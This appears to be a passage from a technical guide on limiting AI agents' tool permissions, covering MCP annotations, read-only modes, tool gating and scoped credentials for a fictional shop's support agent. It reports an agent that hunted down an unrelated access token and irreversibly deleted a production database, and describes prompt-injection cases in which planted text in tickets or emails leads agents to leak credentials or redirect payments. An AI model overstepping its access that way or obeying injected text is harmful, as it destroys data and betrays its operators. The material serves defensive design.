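The developer mattdholloway (2025) merged nine Projects tools into three. GitHub put the saving at about 23,000 tokens, or 50%. The nine tools would then have used about 46,000 tokens, or roughly 5,100 each, eight times the per-tool average GitHub measured across its server in 2025. The figure may therefore cover more than the nine descriptions, but the saving was evidently large.

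The merge kept reading and writing separate. In the server's source code, GitHub labels projects_list and projects_get as read-only, and they require only a token with the "read:project" scope. It labels projects_write as destructive and requires the broader "project" scope. But GitHub grouped the different kinds of write together, so an agent that is allowed to add an issue to a project is also allowed to delete items from it.

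In April 2026 the same developer proposed undoing part of this work. In *OSS granular PRs and issues toolsets*, mattdholloway (2026) wrote that the merged tools make it "impossible to selectively enable individual operations". The proposal added 20 single-purpose write tools, 11 for issues and nine for pull requests. A team could then let an agent correct an issue's title without letting it close the issue. Morrow then put the new tools behind a setting that switches between the merged and single-purpose versions. All 20 tools need the same "repo" scope, so a team can separate these operations only through the tool list, not by restricting the token.

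A single-purpose tool can do more than its name suggests. The set_issue_fields tool, which GitHub accepted in *Add granular tool to set issue field values* (mattdholloway, 2026), can delete the custom fields on an issue as well as set or update them.

Merged tools can also gain operations after a team has approved them. In October 2025, pull_request_review_write could create, submit and delete reviews. By June 2026, according to GitHub, it could also mark discussion threads as resolved or reopen them. A team that allowlisted the tool in October would have allowed these new operations without deciding to.

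The simplest safe rule is to merge read tools only with other read tools, and to merge write tools only if nobody would want to allow one and refuse another. This need not make the agent less accurate. In the smart-home benchmark described earlier, small models did as well with one tool for reading and one for control as with a separate tool for each operation.

If a team has to keep a mixed tool, its code can attach permissions to the combination of tool and action:

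```python
PERMISSION = {
    ("manage_order", "view"): "run",
    ("manage_order", "change_address"): "run_and_log_old_value",
    ("manage_order", "cancel"): "ask_customer",
}

def permission_for(tool, action):
    return PERMISSION.get((tool, action), "block")
```

The last line blocks any action that isn't on the list, so an update to the tool can't add a permission unnoticed. This works only if the team controls the code between the model and the tool. Someone else's chat application may only let the team set permissions for a whole tool, not for each action.

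### MCP's four annotations

The labels in GitHub's source code are Model Context Protocol (MCP) annotations, which a server can attach to a tool to describe its behaviour. The protocol has included four behavioural annotations since March 2025. The table gives their defaults and the uses that MCP maintainers suggest.

| Annotation | What "true" means | Default | What a client can do when it is true |
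|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation |
| destructiveHint | The tool may delete or overwrite, rather than only add | True | Show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside systems, such as the web | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

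*MCP tool annotations* (2026) explains that the second and third annotations matter only for write tools. The defaults are deliberately pessimistic. If a developer adds no annotations, the client (the application that runs the agent and connects it to MCP servers) should assume that the tool writes, may destroy data, isn't safe to repeat and reaches the outside world.

All four are hints because the server's developer writes them and nothing in the protocol checks them. A malicious server can label a file-deleting tool as read-only. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The documentation for the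 protocol's Java library, Model Context Protocol's *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, is closer to Hosmer's view and rules out basing decisions about tool use on an untrusted server's annotations.

Hints are more useful when the same organisation runs the server and the agent. The shop wrote its own tools, so it can let its software run any tool marked as read-only without asking. It should still enforce its guarantees in code, since a developer can accidentally set the wrong flag.

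In practice, clients mostly use annotations to decide when to ask for confirmation. The maintainers wrote in March 2026 that no MCP client let users filter tools by annotation or showed annotations in its approval prompts. Many servers had no annotations. Even the protocol's example server had them on only one of its 18 tools until May 2026, when the project accepted *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*, a fix from olaservo (2026).

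The word "destructive" is also misleading. MCP uses it for deleting and overwriting, whereas the shop cares whether it can undo an action. Each of the shop's write tools is destructive in one sense but not the other.

| Write tool | Destructive in MCP's sense? | Can the shop undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| change_delivery_address | Yes, it overwrites the address | Yes, until the warehouse packs the order |
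| cancel_order | Yes, it overwrites the order's status | Yes, for 30 minutes |
| request_refund | No, it adds a refund | No, once the money has gone |
| send_order_update | No, it adds a message | No |

A developer who follows the maintainers' advice to set destructiveHint to false on additive operations would mark refunds and emails as non-destructive. A client that relied on the hint would warn the customer about an address change, which is easy to reverse, but not about the refund. The shop leaves destructiveHint at its default of true for all four tools and keeps its own list of actions it can't undo.

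None of the four annotations indicates whether a tool reads private data. Five proposals for new or related annotations were open in March 2026. GitHub and OpenAI jointly wrote one, on trust and sensitivity, after running into gaps while using MCP in their products. Another proposed a broad set of annotations for governance and user interfaces, and the other three each proposed a single flag, named unsafeOutputHint, secretHint and trustedHint. With better annotations, a client could detect that a conversation has involved private data and then block tools that reach the outside world.

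A Model Context Protocol interest group is considering six proposals, but it can only make recommendations. It is also discussing runtime annotations, which could change from one call to the next. These might solve the problem with mixed tools, because manage_order could count as read-only for "view" and destructive for "cancel". The July 2026 version of the protocol adopted none of this, judging by the changes listed in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026).

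### How GitHub's read-only mode works

GitHub's server enforces one of these hints. When a user starts it in read-only mode, it offers only tools with readOnlyHint set to true. This mode overrides every other setting, so a write tool stays unavailable even if the user has enabled it by name.

*Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026), by the Japanese IT company Classmethod, describes a test of whether a client can still call the write tools that read-only mode hides. The tester started the server in this mode and called create_repository, which was missing from the list of tools. The server replied that the tool was unknown and created nothing, so the mode blocks write tools as well as hiding them.

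The code treats a tool without annotations as a write tool, so a forgotten label makes the tool unavailable in read-only mode but does no harm. A write tool wrongly labeled as read-only would still be able to make changes. The mode also depends on how GitHub merged its tools. If one tool both read and edited issues, read-only mode would have to either remove the agent's access to issues or let it change them.

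Read-only modes enforced only in the tool layer have had flaws, including one that a user reported to GitHub, so teams should also use a limited access token or a read-only database role.

### What read-only does not stop

A read-only agent can still leak data. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", described the conditions for this kind of theft. An agent is vulnerable, according to Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, if it combines three things:

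- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker can influence
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

The shop's original agent had all three, since it could query the customer table, read delivery notes and email anyone. The three can also come from different MCP servers, so a team has to assess all the tools together.

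In 2025 the security company General Analysis showed that Supabase's MCP server could provide all three by itself. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) summarises the demonstration, in which a developer asks a coding agent to list the latest support tickets. One ticket contains instructions from an attacker. The agent reads a private table of access credentials and adds its contents to the ticket as a new message that the attacker can read.

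A read-only setting would have removed the external communication, because the agent sent the data out by writing it to the database. The agent would still have read the attacker's instructions and could still have read the private table. If it had also had a tool for posting elsewhere, it could have sent the data out that way. Willison accepted that read-only access removes one of the three conditions but still called the remaining risk enormous.

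Supabase replied that no customer had reported a leak through MCP and that its row-level security, a set of rules about which rows each database user can see, had remained in force. But it acknowledged that the server in the demonstration had elevated privileges, and according to Willison, those privileges bypassed the rules. The company agreed with the main criticism, writing that prompt injection remains the number one concern "even in read-only mode" and that warnings to the model and automatic detection had reduced the risk without eliminating it.

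Supabase's main recommendation is to connect agents only to development databases or anonymised data. This is good advice for someone building an application, but the shop can't follow it because a support agent has to see real orders.

#### Reads that send data

Some tools that look like read tools can also send data. To fetch a web page, an agent sends a request to an address, and that address can contain stolen information. Willison points out that loading an image or giving the user a link to click can also send data this way. A tool that can fetch any web page therefore belongs with the write tools if the agent also has private data, even though the tool changes nothing.

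The shop's track_parcel tool has a small version of this problem because it sends the agent's input to the courier's server. If the tool accepted any text as a tracking number, a manipulated agent could enter a customer's address instead. The shop's code therefore checks that the number belongs to one of the customer's orders before sending it.

An agent can also leak data through its replies, without a write tool. If the shop had kept execute_sql but made it read-only, an attacker could still have opened a chat, persuaded the agent to look up other customers' addresses, and read them in the answer.

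Messages are easy to misclassify for the opposite reason, since sending one may not change the shop's database. A developer who thinks of writing as changing records could label send_order_update as read-only, even though it emails the customer. GitHub's guide recommends its read-only setup for "leaving comments" on pull requests, which is probably a mistake, because posting a comment is a write. In a public repository, a comment can also publish private data.

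#### Reads with side effects

Reading can also have side effects. Opening an email may mark it as read, using a one-time download link may disable it, and some data providers charge for each lookup. In PostgreSQL, a SELECT statement can call a function that modifies data, so a filter that allows every statement beginning with SELECT doesn't make a tool read-only.

For each read tool, the team should ask what would happen if the agent called it a thousand times. A thousand calls to get_order would make the database slightly busier. If the courier charged two cents per lookup, a thousand calls to track_parcel would cost €20, and an agent stuck in a loop could make many more. The shop therefore limits the number of parcel lookups in each conversation.

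#### Removing a different condition

Read-only access blocks only some of the ways to send data out, so a team can also restrict the untrusted content or the private data. GitHub's server has a "lockdown mode" that restricts untrusted content in public repositories by checking whether the author of an issue or comment has permission to change the code. If the author doesn't, the server returns an error when the agent tries to read the issue, or leaves out the comment. This would block many injected instructions, but it would also make the agent useless for sorting bug reports from the public.

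The shop can't do the same, because customers must be able to message its agent. Even with only the three read tools, the agent would see untrusted text in the chat, in delivery addresses and perhaps in the courier's tracking updates, and it would still send replies. The shop's main protection is still the customer condition in its two queries, so whoever receives a reply is already entitled to the data in it.

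A malicious tracking update could still lead the agent to show a customer a fake payment link, or an image whose address contains the customer's details. The shop's chat window therefore loads no outside images and makes links clickable only if they lead to the shop's or courier's site.

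## Withholding destructive tools until a workflow needs them

The shop's agent can call cancel_order in every conversation, although most customers only want to know where their parcel is. The old logs contain 640 cancellations and 9,300 lookups. Customers don't need the tool during a lookup, but anyone who injects an instruction could use it. The shop could withhold it until a customer asks to cancel an order.

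Withholding destructive tools until they are needed applies least privilege to when an agent has a tool, as well as to which tools it has. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) recommends that an agent give up any extra right as soon as it finishes the action that required it. There are four common ways to decide what an agent can use at a given moment, and a team can combine them.

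| Method | When the choice happens | Available during a parcel lookup | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set per role | Before deployment | All seven tools | The role's riskiest tool is always there |
| Set chosen from the request | Once, before the agent reads anything else | get_order, track_parcel | Misses tools that turn out to be necessary later |
| Set recomputed at each step | Before every call | One or more read tools | Extra delay, and injected text may influence the choice |
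| Release after approval | When the agent wants to take a risky action | The read tools | People stop reading the requests |

The shop already gives each agent a fixed set of tools, with seven for the customer-facing agent and more for the staff assistant. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a study of medical agents, recommends enforcing roles like these on the MCP server, so that each role can reach only its own tools.

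A team can also divide a job among several agents, but injected text can travel between them. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, built a group of agents that pays a company's suppliers. One reads email, another approves payments and a third makes them. Alhindi sent an email from a supplier's address with a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. The note reached the coordinating agent, which never reads email, in 23 of 40 runs, and in seven of those the agent changed the account. Replacing the email agent with a simple program that extracted only four fields from each invoice stopped this in all 40 runs. The shop can't use this fix because its agent has to read what customers write.

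### Choosing the tools once, from the request

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that many later studies of prompt injection use. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack chat, a travel agency and a bank. It combines 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. In each case, a tool returns text that contains the attacker's instruction.

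One defence they tested is a tool filter. Before the agent reads any outside content, the model sees the user's request and the full list of tools and names the ones the task requires. The software removes the rest. If the user asks for a summary of their emails, the agent might keep only read_email. An injected instruction can't influence this choice because the model hasn't read it yet.

Without a defence, GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in 47.7% of cases. With the filter, this fell to 7.5%, and the agent completed 56% of the users' tasks while under attack, up from 50%. The filter works well on this benchmark because many of the users' tasks only read data, while the attackers' goals require writing or sending something.

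In 17% of the test cases, however, the tools for the user's task are also enough for the attack. An agent that has to pay a bill needs a tool for sending money, and an attacker can try to use the same tool to send money to someone else. The filter can also fail when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need, for example because the actual task is in a message it has to read. And if a user gives the agent several tasks in one conversation, an attacker can inject an instruction to wait until the right tool becomes available. Support conversations often include several tasks, since a customer may ask about a parcel and then decide to cancel a different order.

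It isn't clear how much the filter reduces the agent's usefulness. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, recalculated AgentDojo's published results for 76 of the tasks and found no loss. Without attacks, the agent completed 69.7% of them with the filter and 67.1% without it. But when Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026) ran the same defence themselves in *AgenTRIM*, the share of tasks completed without attacks fell from 71.1% to 62.8%.

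Shavit also had GPT-5.2 write a list of permitted tools for each task, then compared the lists with recorded runs. In at least 15% of harmless tasks, the agent used a tool that the list left out. Always allowing tools that only read the user's own data reduced the share of harmless tasks with a blocked call from 16.2% to 8.8%. It didn't let any more attacks reach their harmful step, because that step was nearly always a write or an outside request. Shavit still restricted one read tool, get_webpage, because it can send data out. These figures come from replaying old runs, so they don't measure how an agent would have responded to a blocked call.

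This is a good reason for the shop to leave its three read tools available and concentrate on the four that write. Most of AgentDojo's results also come from models that are easier to fool than current ones. In a small trial by Shavit, GPT-5.2 followed none of 20 injected instructions, even without a defence. *Trident* (2026) reports that AgentDojo's attacks succeeded between 0.0% and 34.1% of the time against four undefended models, but attacks from a second benchmark, ReplanInject, succeeded more often against all four. A model that resists AgentDojo's attacks may still fall for others.

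### Why a hidden tool must also be uncallable

Removing a tool's description from the list doesn't necessarily stop the agent from calling it. A model requests a tool by writing its name, which it may know from earlier in the conversation or from the injected text. If the software runs any tool it recognises, the call goes through. In GitHub's read-only mode, as described earlier, the server prevented this by refusing a call to a tool it had hidden.

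Tool calls have to be refused somewhere neither the agent nor the user can interfere. *Why Trust Your Agent?* points out that a logged-in user can bypass checks in their own application by intercepting and altering its traffic. The shop's server should therefore check each call, including repeat calls to a tool it has already allowed.

Alhindi measured the effect of refusing tool calls by itself, using AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks. The agent ran on seL4, a small operating system kernel whose core has machine-checked proofs of correctness. GPT-4o-mini saw descriptions of every tool in both conditions. In one condition it could call all of them, and in the other the kernel refused any call to a tool the task didn't require. The attack success rate fell from 48% to 7%, and the kernel refused 2,095 calls made under attack. If the restriction had only been an instruction to the model, nothing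 would have stopped those calls.

All the remaining attacks used tools that the user's task needed. About half used the payment tool to send money to the attacker. Alhindi also replaced the model with a script that made every call the attacker wanted. The kernel still stopped 181 of 248 attacks, but 67 (27%) succeeded with the task's own tools. This suggests that fewer attacks succeeded against real models partly because the models didn't follow some injections, rather than because the restricted tool set made those attacks impossible.

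These are favourable conditions, because Alhindi took each task's permissions from the benchmark's own solutions. A team that grants permissions before it knows the task would have to grant more of them. The idea doesn't require a special kernel, though. An ordinary server can enforce the restriction by refusing calls, as long as the agent has no other route to the tool.

### Recomputing the tool set at each step

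In a plan-then-execute design, one model writes the whole plan before the agent reads any outside content, and a separate component carries it out. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends giving that component only the tool for its current step. If the plan is to calculate a total and email it, the component has only a calculator in the first step and only send_email in the second, so an instruction that appears during the calculation can't make it send an email then.

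The attacker's text can still end up in the email the second step sends. A fixed plan also can't adapt when a step returns something unexpected, and letting the agent revise its plan may let the attacker revise it too. *Trident* describes this problem in Progent, a system that checks tool calls against a written policy. Progent can update the policy after reading tool results, so an injected instruction can widen what the policy allows.

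Betser and colleagues' system, AgenTRIM, doesn't need a complete plan. It labels each tool low-risk or high-risk, by default based on whether the tool changes anything. At each step, it checks which tools the agent proposes to call.

| The agent proposes | Tools available at this step |
|---|---|
| Only low-risk tools | All low-risk tools |
| Only high-risk tools | Exactly the ones it proposed |
| A mixture | All low-risk tools, while the high-risk calls wait |

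The rule in the second row gives the agent the dangerous tool it requests, so the rule can't provide much protection by itself. A second model has to approve each high-risk call. It receives a short summary of the task's progress but not the agent's reasoning. However, AgenTRIM writes that summary partly from the results of earlier tool calls, so an attacker's text could still reach the second model indirectly.

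On AgentDojo, AgenTRIM reduced the attack success rate from 24.3% to 2.3%, compared with 4.6% for the simple tool filter. When there were no attacks, it also completed more tasks than the undefended agent (77.1% against 71.1%), possibly because the progress summaries kept the agent from repeating itself. It cost about twice as much, and the average time per task rose from 4.9 to 8.8 seconds.

On the Slack tasks, 12.7% of attacks succeeded against AgenTRIM, compared with 4.0% against the filter. Most of the successful attacks against AgenTRIM came from a single injected instruction that told the agent to open a web page. AgenTRIM counts opening a page as a low-risk read, so the tool stayed available, whereas the filter could remove it. This supports the earlier advice to group tools that can fetch any web page with the write tools.

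### Risk-Aware Causal Gating

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) proposes Risk-Aware Causal Gating, which releases a risky tool only when the task has reached a point that requires it and a trusted source has established that the action is authorised. The method doesn't rely on a second model's judgement. It extends a filter from the same researchers' *ToolChoiceConfusion*. That filter shows the agent only tools that lead from the current situation to the goal, without accounting for how dangerous they are.

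#### Tool contracts and authorisation facts

The method represents the current situation as a set of facts, such as "the agent has found the email". The developer writes a contract for each tool in terms of these facts.

| Part of the contract | Meaning | For send_email |
|---|---|---|
| Description | What the tool does | Sends an email |
| Required facts | What must be true before it can run | A draft exists |
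| Effects | Facts it adds when it runs | email_sent |
| Cost | A number, 1 per call in the experiments | 1 |
| Risk level | Low, medium or high | High |
| Authorisation facts | What must be true before the agent may see the tool | recipient_confirmed |

Low-risk tools only read data or work within the agent's own task. Medium-risk tools change the user's data in a limited or reversible way. High-risk tools move money or have effects that are irreversible or visible to outsiders. If a tool could fit two levels, the developer chooses the higher one. These levels suit the shop better than MCP's destructive hint, which would miss refunds and emails.

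An authorisation fact is useful only if an attacker can't create it. The method therefore lets only trusted sources, such as a user's click or a system check, set one. A tool that copies text from emails or web pages into the agent's context may never set an authorisation fact from that text.

#### The path score and the gate

Before each step, the software searches for sequences of tools that lead from the current facts to the goal. It gives each sequence a score and chooses the lowest:

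score = total cost + λ × total risk

A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool adds 1 and a high-risk tool adds 4. The developer sets the penalty λ to control how strongly the agent should avoid risk.

Suppose the agent can reach its goal with one high-risk call or three low-risk calls. The shortcut scores 1 + 4λ and the longer path scores 3. If λ is 0.25, the shortcut wins by 2 to 3. If λ is 2, it loses by 9 to 3. The two are equal when λ is 0.5, and in general the switch happens at:

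λ = (steps in the safe path − steps in the risky path) ÷ 4

A safe path that is five steps longer therefore wins if λ is above 1.25.

The gate then looks at the tools that the best path needs next:

available = { t : t is next on the path, and t is low-risk or all its authorisation facts hold }

If this leaves no tools, the software offers the lowest-risk tool that can establish a missing fact, such as one that asks the user to confirm a payment. The software checks again after that tool runs. If no trusted tool can establish the fact, the software keeps the risky tool unavailable and returns a message asking for help from the user or another system. The task then stops, which is inconvenient but safer than releasing the tool anyway.

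#### Sending a reply to Dana

In one test task, the user asks the agent to write and send a reply to Dana's email about the budget. At the start, the agent knows only the folder and Dana's name.

| Step | What has become true | Next tool | Status of send_email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing yet | search_emails | Withheld |
| 2 | The agent has found the email | read_email | Withheld |
| 3 | The agent has read it, and recipient_confirmed holds | create_draft | Authorised, but not yet needed |
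| 4 | A draft exists | send_email | Available |

If Dana's email contains an instruction to forward the conversation to a stranger, the agent reads it at the end of step 2, when it has no tool for sending anything. In a similar task where the user asks only for a summary, send_email never becomes available.

The example also has a weakness because recipient_confirmed doesn't control which address the agent enters at step 4. The call to read_email that authorises send_email also brings the attacker's text into the conversation. The text can't forge the authorisation, because the code takes the recipient from the email's verified metadata, but a manipulated agent could still send the reply to someone else once send_email is available. Iyer and Suresh Babu acknowledge that the gate doesn't prevent bad inputs to a tool after its release.

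Facts in their model also never expire. Once recipient_confirmed becomes true, it remains true for the rest of the task, so send_email stays authorised even after the agent has sent the email the user wanted. In a real system, each authorisation should cover one specific action and expire after use.

### How well the gate works

Iyer and Suresh Babu tested the method on their own benchmark, RiskGate, which has 100 simulated tools and 182 tasks. They designed 80 of the tasks to make a risky tool look attractive before it was authorised, and added three differently worded injections to each. The main test used a simple program in place of a language model, and this program follows an injected instruction whenever the necessary tool is available.

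| Method | Risky tools visible per step | Injections that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 26 | 100% | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Tools that can currently run | 1.51 | 75% | 100% |
| Earlier filter, which ignores risk | 0.20 | 25% | 100% |
| Gate with λ = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0% | 89% |
| Gate with λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0% | 100% |

The 26 risky tools include medium-risk ones. The severity scores published with the results imply that 23 are high-risk and three are medium-risk.

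Most of the drop from 26 visible tools to 0.18 comes from the earlier filter, which shows only tools that the task needs next and had already reduced the number to 0.20. The gate then blocks the remaining 25% of injections, where a risky tool offered a shortcut to the goal.

With the penalty set at λ = 0.5, the gate blocked half of the tasks that legitimately needed a risky tool. The penalty was too low to stop the software from repeatedly choosing the dangerous shortcut, which the gate then blocked. This over-blocking, as Iyer and Suresh Babu call it, disappeared at λ = 1 and above, so a team that finds its agent blocked too often may, counterintuitively, need to raise the penalty.

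They also tested seven language models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B, with 240 injection attempts for each model and method. Each model called a high-risk tool in exactly 25% of attempts with the earlier filter and in none with the gate. The gate used about 17% more tokens because it sometimes added a step to obtain authorisation.

The identical 25% result for all seven models comes from the benchmark's design, where 20 of the 80 tasks contain a shortcut that the earlier filter exposes. It is unlikely to mean that the models are equally easy to fool. The researchers also required the models to choose a tool wherever the interface allowed it. With so few tools available, a model that would otherwise have refused may have had little choice. This part of the experiment confirms that the software withheld the right tools, but it is weak evidence of how often these models would follow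 an injection in practice.

The gate's protection also depends entirely on the authorisation facts. When the researchers let injected text forge them, 25% of injections succeeded, the same rate as without the gate. Incorrect risk labels would cause a similar failure. The researchers wrote both the tasks and the attacks in their synthetic benchmark, and they haven't yet tested the method on AgentDojo or another independent benchmark.

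No benchmark is needed to show that an agent can't use a tool the server refuses to run. We don't yet know how often developers would write correct contracts for real tools, or how many legitimate tasks would get stuck when the contracts were wrong.

### Asking a person to release the tool

Del Rosario and colleagues recommend that an agent pause for human approval before any critical or irreversible action. This can stop attacks that use the task's own tools, since a person can notice that a payment is going to the wrong account. In every attack that succeeded in *Trident*'s tests of its own defence, the user was first shown a request containing the attacker's call, so a user who read every request carefully could have stopped them all.

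People don't read every request carefully, especially when there are many. FIDES, a defence that tracks where data came from, sent the user about two requests per run in 18 tasks where the agent's next step depended on the content it read. A support employee supervising 100 such conversations a day would receive about 200 requests. Zhang and colleagues warn that people often switch off security measures that are too burdensome. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should measure the burden on users, the delay and the number of wrongly refused actions, as well as the attacks prevented.

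A team can reduce the number of requests by having another model review blocked calls first, which helps when the original list missed a necessary tool. Shavit tested this with GPT-5.2, which saw the user's request, the plan and the earlier calls, but none of the text that tools had returned. The model released only one of 238 malicious calls and 23 of the 73 harmless calls that the system had flagged, so about two thirds of the harmless calls remained blocked. Each review took about 3.6 seconds.

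Another advantage of the shop's confirmation button is that the customer gives the approval. A customer sees the button only when cancelling an order and knows whether they want to cancel it. Staff approving the 640 cancellations in the log would have clicked the same button hundreds of times without knowing what the customers wanted.

### Removing tools or masking them

Changing the tool list during a conversation can make an agent slower and more expensive. Model providers usually save their processing of the beginning of a prompt and reuse it for the next call, which is known as prompt caching. Tool descriptions normally come near the beginning, so if the software removes one, the provider has to reprocess everything after it, including the conversation so far.

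Withholding tools can also confuse the model. If cancel_order disappears from the list after an agent cancels an order, the conversation still contains a call to a tool that is no longer listed. The model may try to call it again or misunderstand what happened. And if the tool is missing from the start, the agent may tell a customer that it can't cancel orders, even though it could after a confirmation.

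The developers of the general-purpose agent Manus mask tools instead of removing them. The tool descriptions stay in the prompt, but the software prevents the model from selecting certain tools at the current step. This preserves the cache and keeps the conversation consistent. Masking requires some control over how the model generates its output, which not every provider offers, and it doesn't save space in the context window.

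A simpler version leaves the tool visible but blocks calls to it. Alhindi did this, and it may have made the agent less useful. Without attacks, the restricted agent completed 58% of tasks and the unrestricted one completed 68%, although this difference could be due to chance. Some tasks failed because the model tried to use an unavailable tool. A clear error message naming an available alternative might have helped.

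Masking affects only what the model selects, so the server still has to refuse calls to masked tools. Removing descriptions makes more sense for an agent with hundreds of tools, because of the space and accuracy problems described earlier. The shop has only seven tools, so it keeps the same list throughout each conversation and controls what the tools can do.

### Gating cancel_order

The shop treats a cancellation as a high-risk action that needs three authorisation facts. Each fact applies to one order number, and the model can't set any of them.

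| Fact | What establishes it |
|---|---|
| The order belongs to this customer | The login session and the order database |
| The warehouse hasn't packed it | The warehouse system |
| The customer wants to cancel it | A click on the confirmation button |

The third fact creates a small puzzle. If the shop withheld cancel_order until the customer clicked the button, the agent would have no way to make the button appear. Risk-Aware Causal Gating would solve this by first offering a low-risk tool that can establish the missing fact. The shop makes cancel_order itself that tool and moves the actual cancellation into a function that the agent can't call:

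```python
def cancel_order(order_id, session):
    order = find_order(order_id, session.customer_id)
    if order is None:
        return error("ORDER_NOT_FOUND",
                     "Call list_my_orders for the order numbers.")
    if order.packed:
        return error("ALREADY_PACKED",
                     "Call get_order for the tracking number.")
    show_cancel_button(order)  # shows a preview, changes nothing
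    return "The customer has to confirm in the chat window."
```

def on_cancel_click(order_id, session):  # not a tool
    order = find_order(order_id, session.customer_id)
    if order is None or order.packed:
        return show_message("This order can no longer be cancelled.")
    start_cancellation(order)  # 30-minute hold, then the refund
```

The second function checks the order again because the warehouse may have packed it while the customer was deciding. The click authorises cancelling one order, once, so it avoids the problem with recipient_confirmed, which stayed true for the rest of the task and didn't restrict who the recipient could be.

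Suppose a malicious tracking update contains an instruction to cancel all of a customer's orders. The agent can display buttons but can't click them. It might try to trick the customer by writing "Press the button to confirm your delivery", but the shop's code sets the button's text, so the customer sees "Cancel order 1041 and refund €84". Someone in a hurry could still press it, but the 30-minute hold gives them time to change their mind.

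The gate doesn't work for customers who can't use the button, such as someone who contacts the shop through a text-only messaging app. The agent has to pass them to a member of staff.

The other three write tools don't need a similar gate, because their inputs and code already limit the damage they can do. For an agent this small, a system like AgenTRIM would nearly double the response time and add little protection. It makes more sense for a general assistant with many dangerous tools and unpredictable tasks.

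The shop's server now controls when a cancellation can happen, but it still performs cancellations with the original admin account, which can call all 60 endpoints. A bug in any of the new tools could therefore do far more damage than the tool's inputs suggest.

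## Backing each tool with limited credentials and server-side checks

The shop's write tools are only partly narrow as long as they share the original admin account. If a bug in cancel_order let the model choose the endpoint, the agent would again have access to the whole admin interface. A similar bug in any other tool that uses the account would give it the same access, and anyone who found the account's password could use the admin interface directly.

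The risk is greater if an agent also has a shell, because it can search files for credentials and send its own requests. A coding agent did this in April 2026.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the one its customers were using. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a separate testing environment, when it found that two credentials didn't match.

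The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed volumes to be deleted. The agent sent a single request, and nine seconds later the production data was gone. The backups were in the same volume, and the newest copy PocketOS could find elsewhere was three months old.

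In its statement, Railway agrees about the token and the request. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that Railway's dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, while the older interface the agent used deleted them immediately. Railway had separate disaster backups and recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Railway confirmed this.

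Smith (2026) writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent found a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. This is probably wrong, because the founder and the provider both describe a Railway token, and both published the request, which went to Railway's address.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says that PocketOS's token had access to the whole account, and that Railway also offered tokens for a single project and environment. But The Daily WTF's *empty pockets* points out that even those tokens allowed every action within their environment. A token for changing production domains could therefore delete production volumes.

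| Limit | Would it have prevented the loss? |
|---|---|
| An instruction not to run destructive commands | No, the agent already had one |
| Narrow MCP tools for Railway | No, the agent could bypass them through its shell |
| A read-only database role | No, the agent deleted the storage underneath the database |
| A token for staging only | Yes, but it couldn't have managed production domains |
| A token for domain changes only | Yes, but Railway didn't offer one |
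| Keeping the token out of the agent's reach | Yes, unless the agent found another |
| Confirmation by a person | Probably, if the person read the request |
| A 48-hour delay before deletion | It wouldn't have stopped the request, but PocketOS could have undone it |

Railway has since added the delay to the interface the agent used. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, whose predefined tools supposedly make it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That is true only if the agent has no other way to reach Railway.

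Credentials can also leak without an agent being involved. In October 2026, attackers broke into Railway and decrypted customers' stored variables in up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000 (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026, *Incident Report*). Such variables often include database passwords and access keys. Narrow credentials limit what a thief can do.

### Five levels of least privilege

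*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes five levels at which a team can apply least privilege to an agent. The shop can enforce each level both outside the model and in its tools.

| Level | What it limits | Main layers that enforce it at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the agent has | Token scopes |
| Invocation | Whether the current step needs the tool | Checks in the order system |
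| Argument | The order, recipient or amount | Row-level security and checks in the order system |
| Data | What a tool returns to the model | Database roles and row-level security |
| Delegation | How much authority one party passes to another | The customer's own rights |

The paper's delegation level concerns what an agent passes to a sub-agent, but the same principle applies to what a user passes to an agent.

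### A database role for each tool

A database role is an account with its own permissions. The get_order tool needs to read 12 columns, including the three it uses only to match and sort rows. In PostgreSQL, the shop can grant exactly those:

```sql
CREATE ROLE get_order_tool LOGIN;

GRANT SELECT (order_id, customer_id, placed_on, status, total,
              delivery_address, tracking_number)
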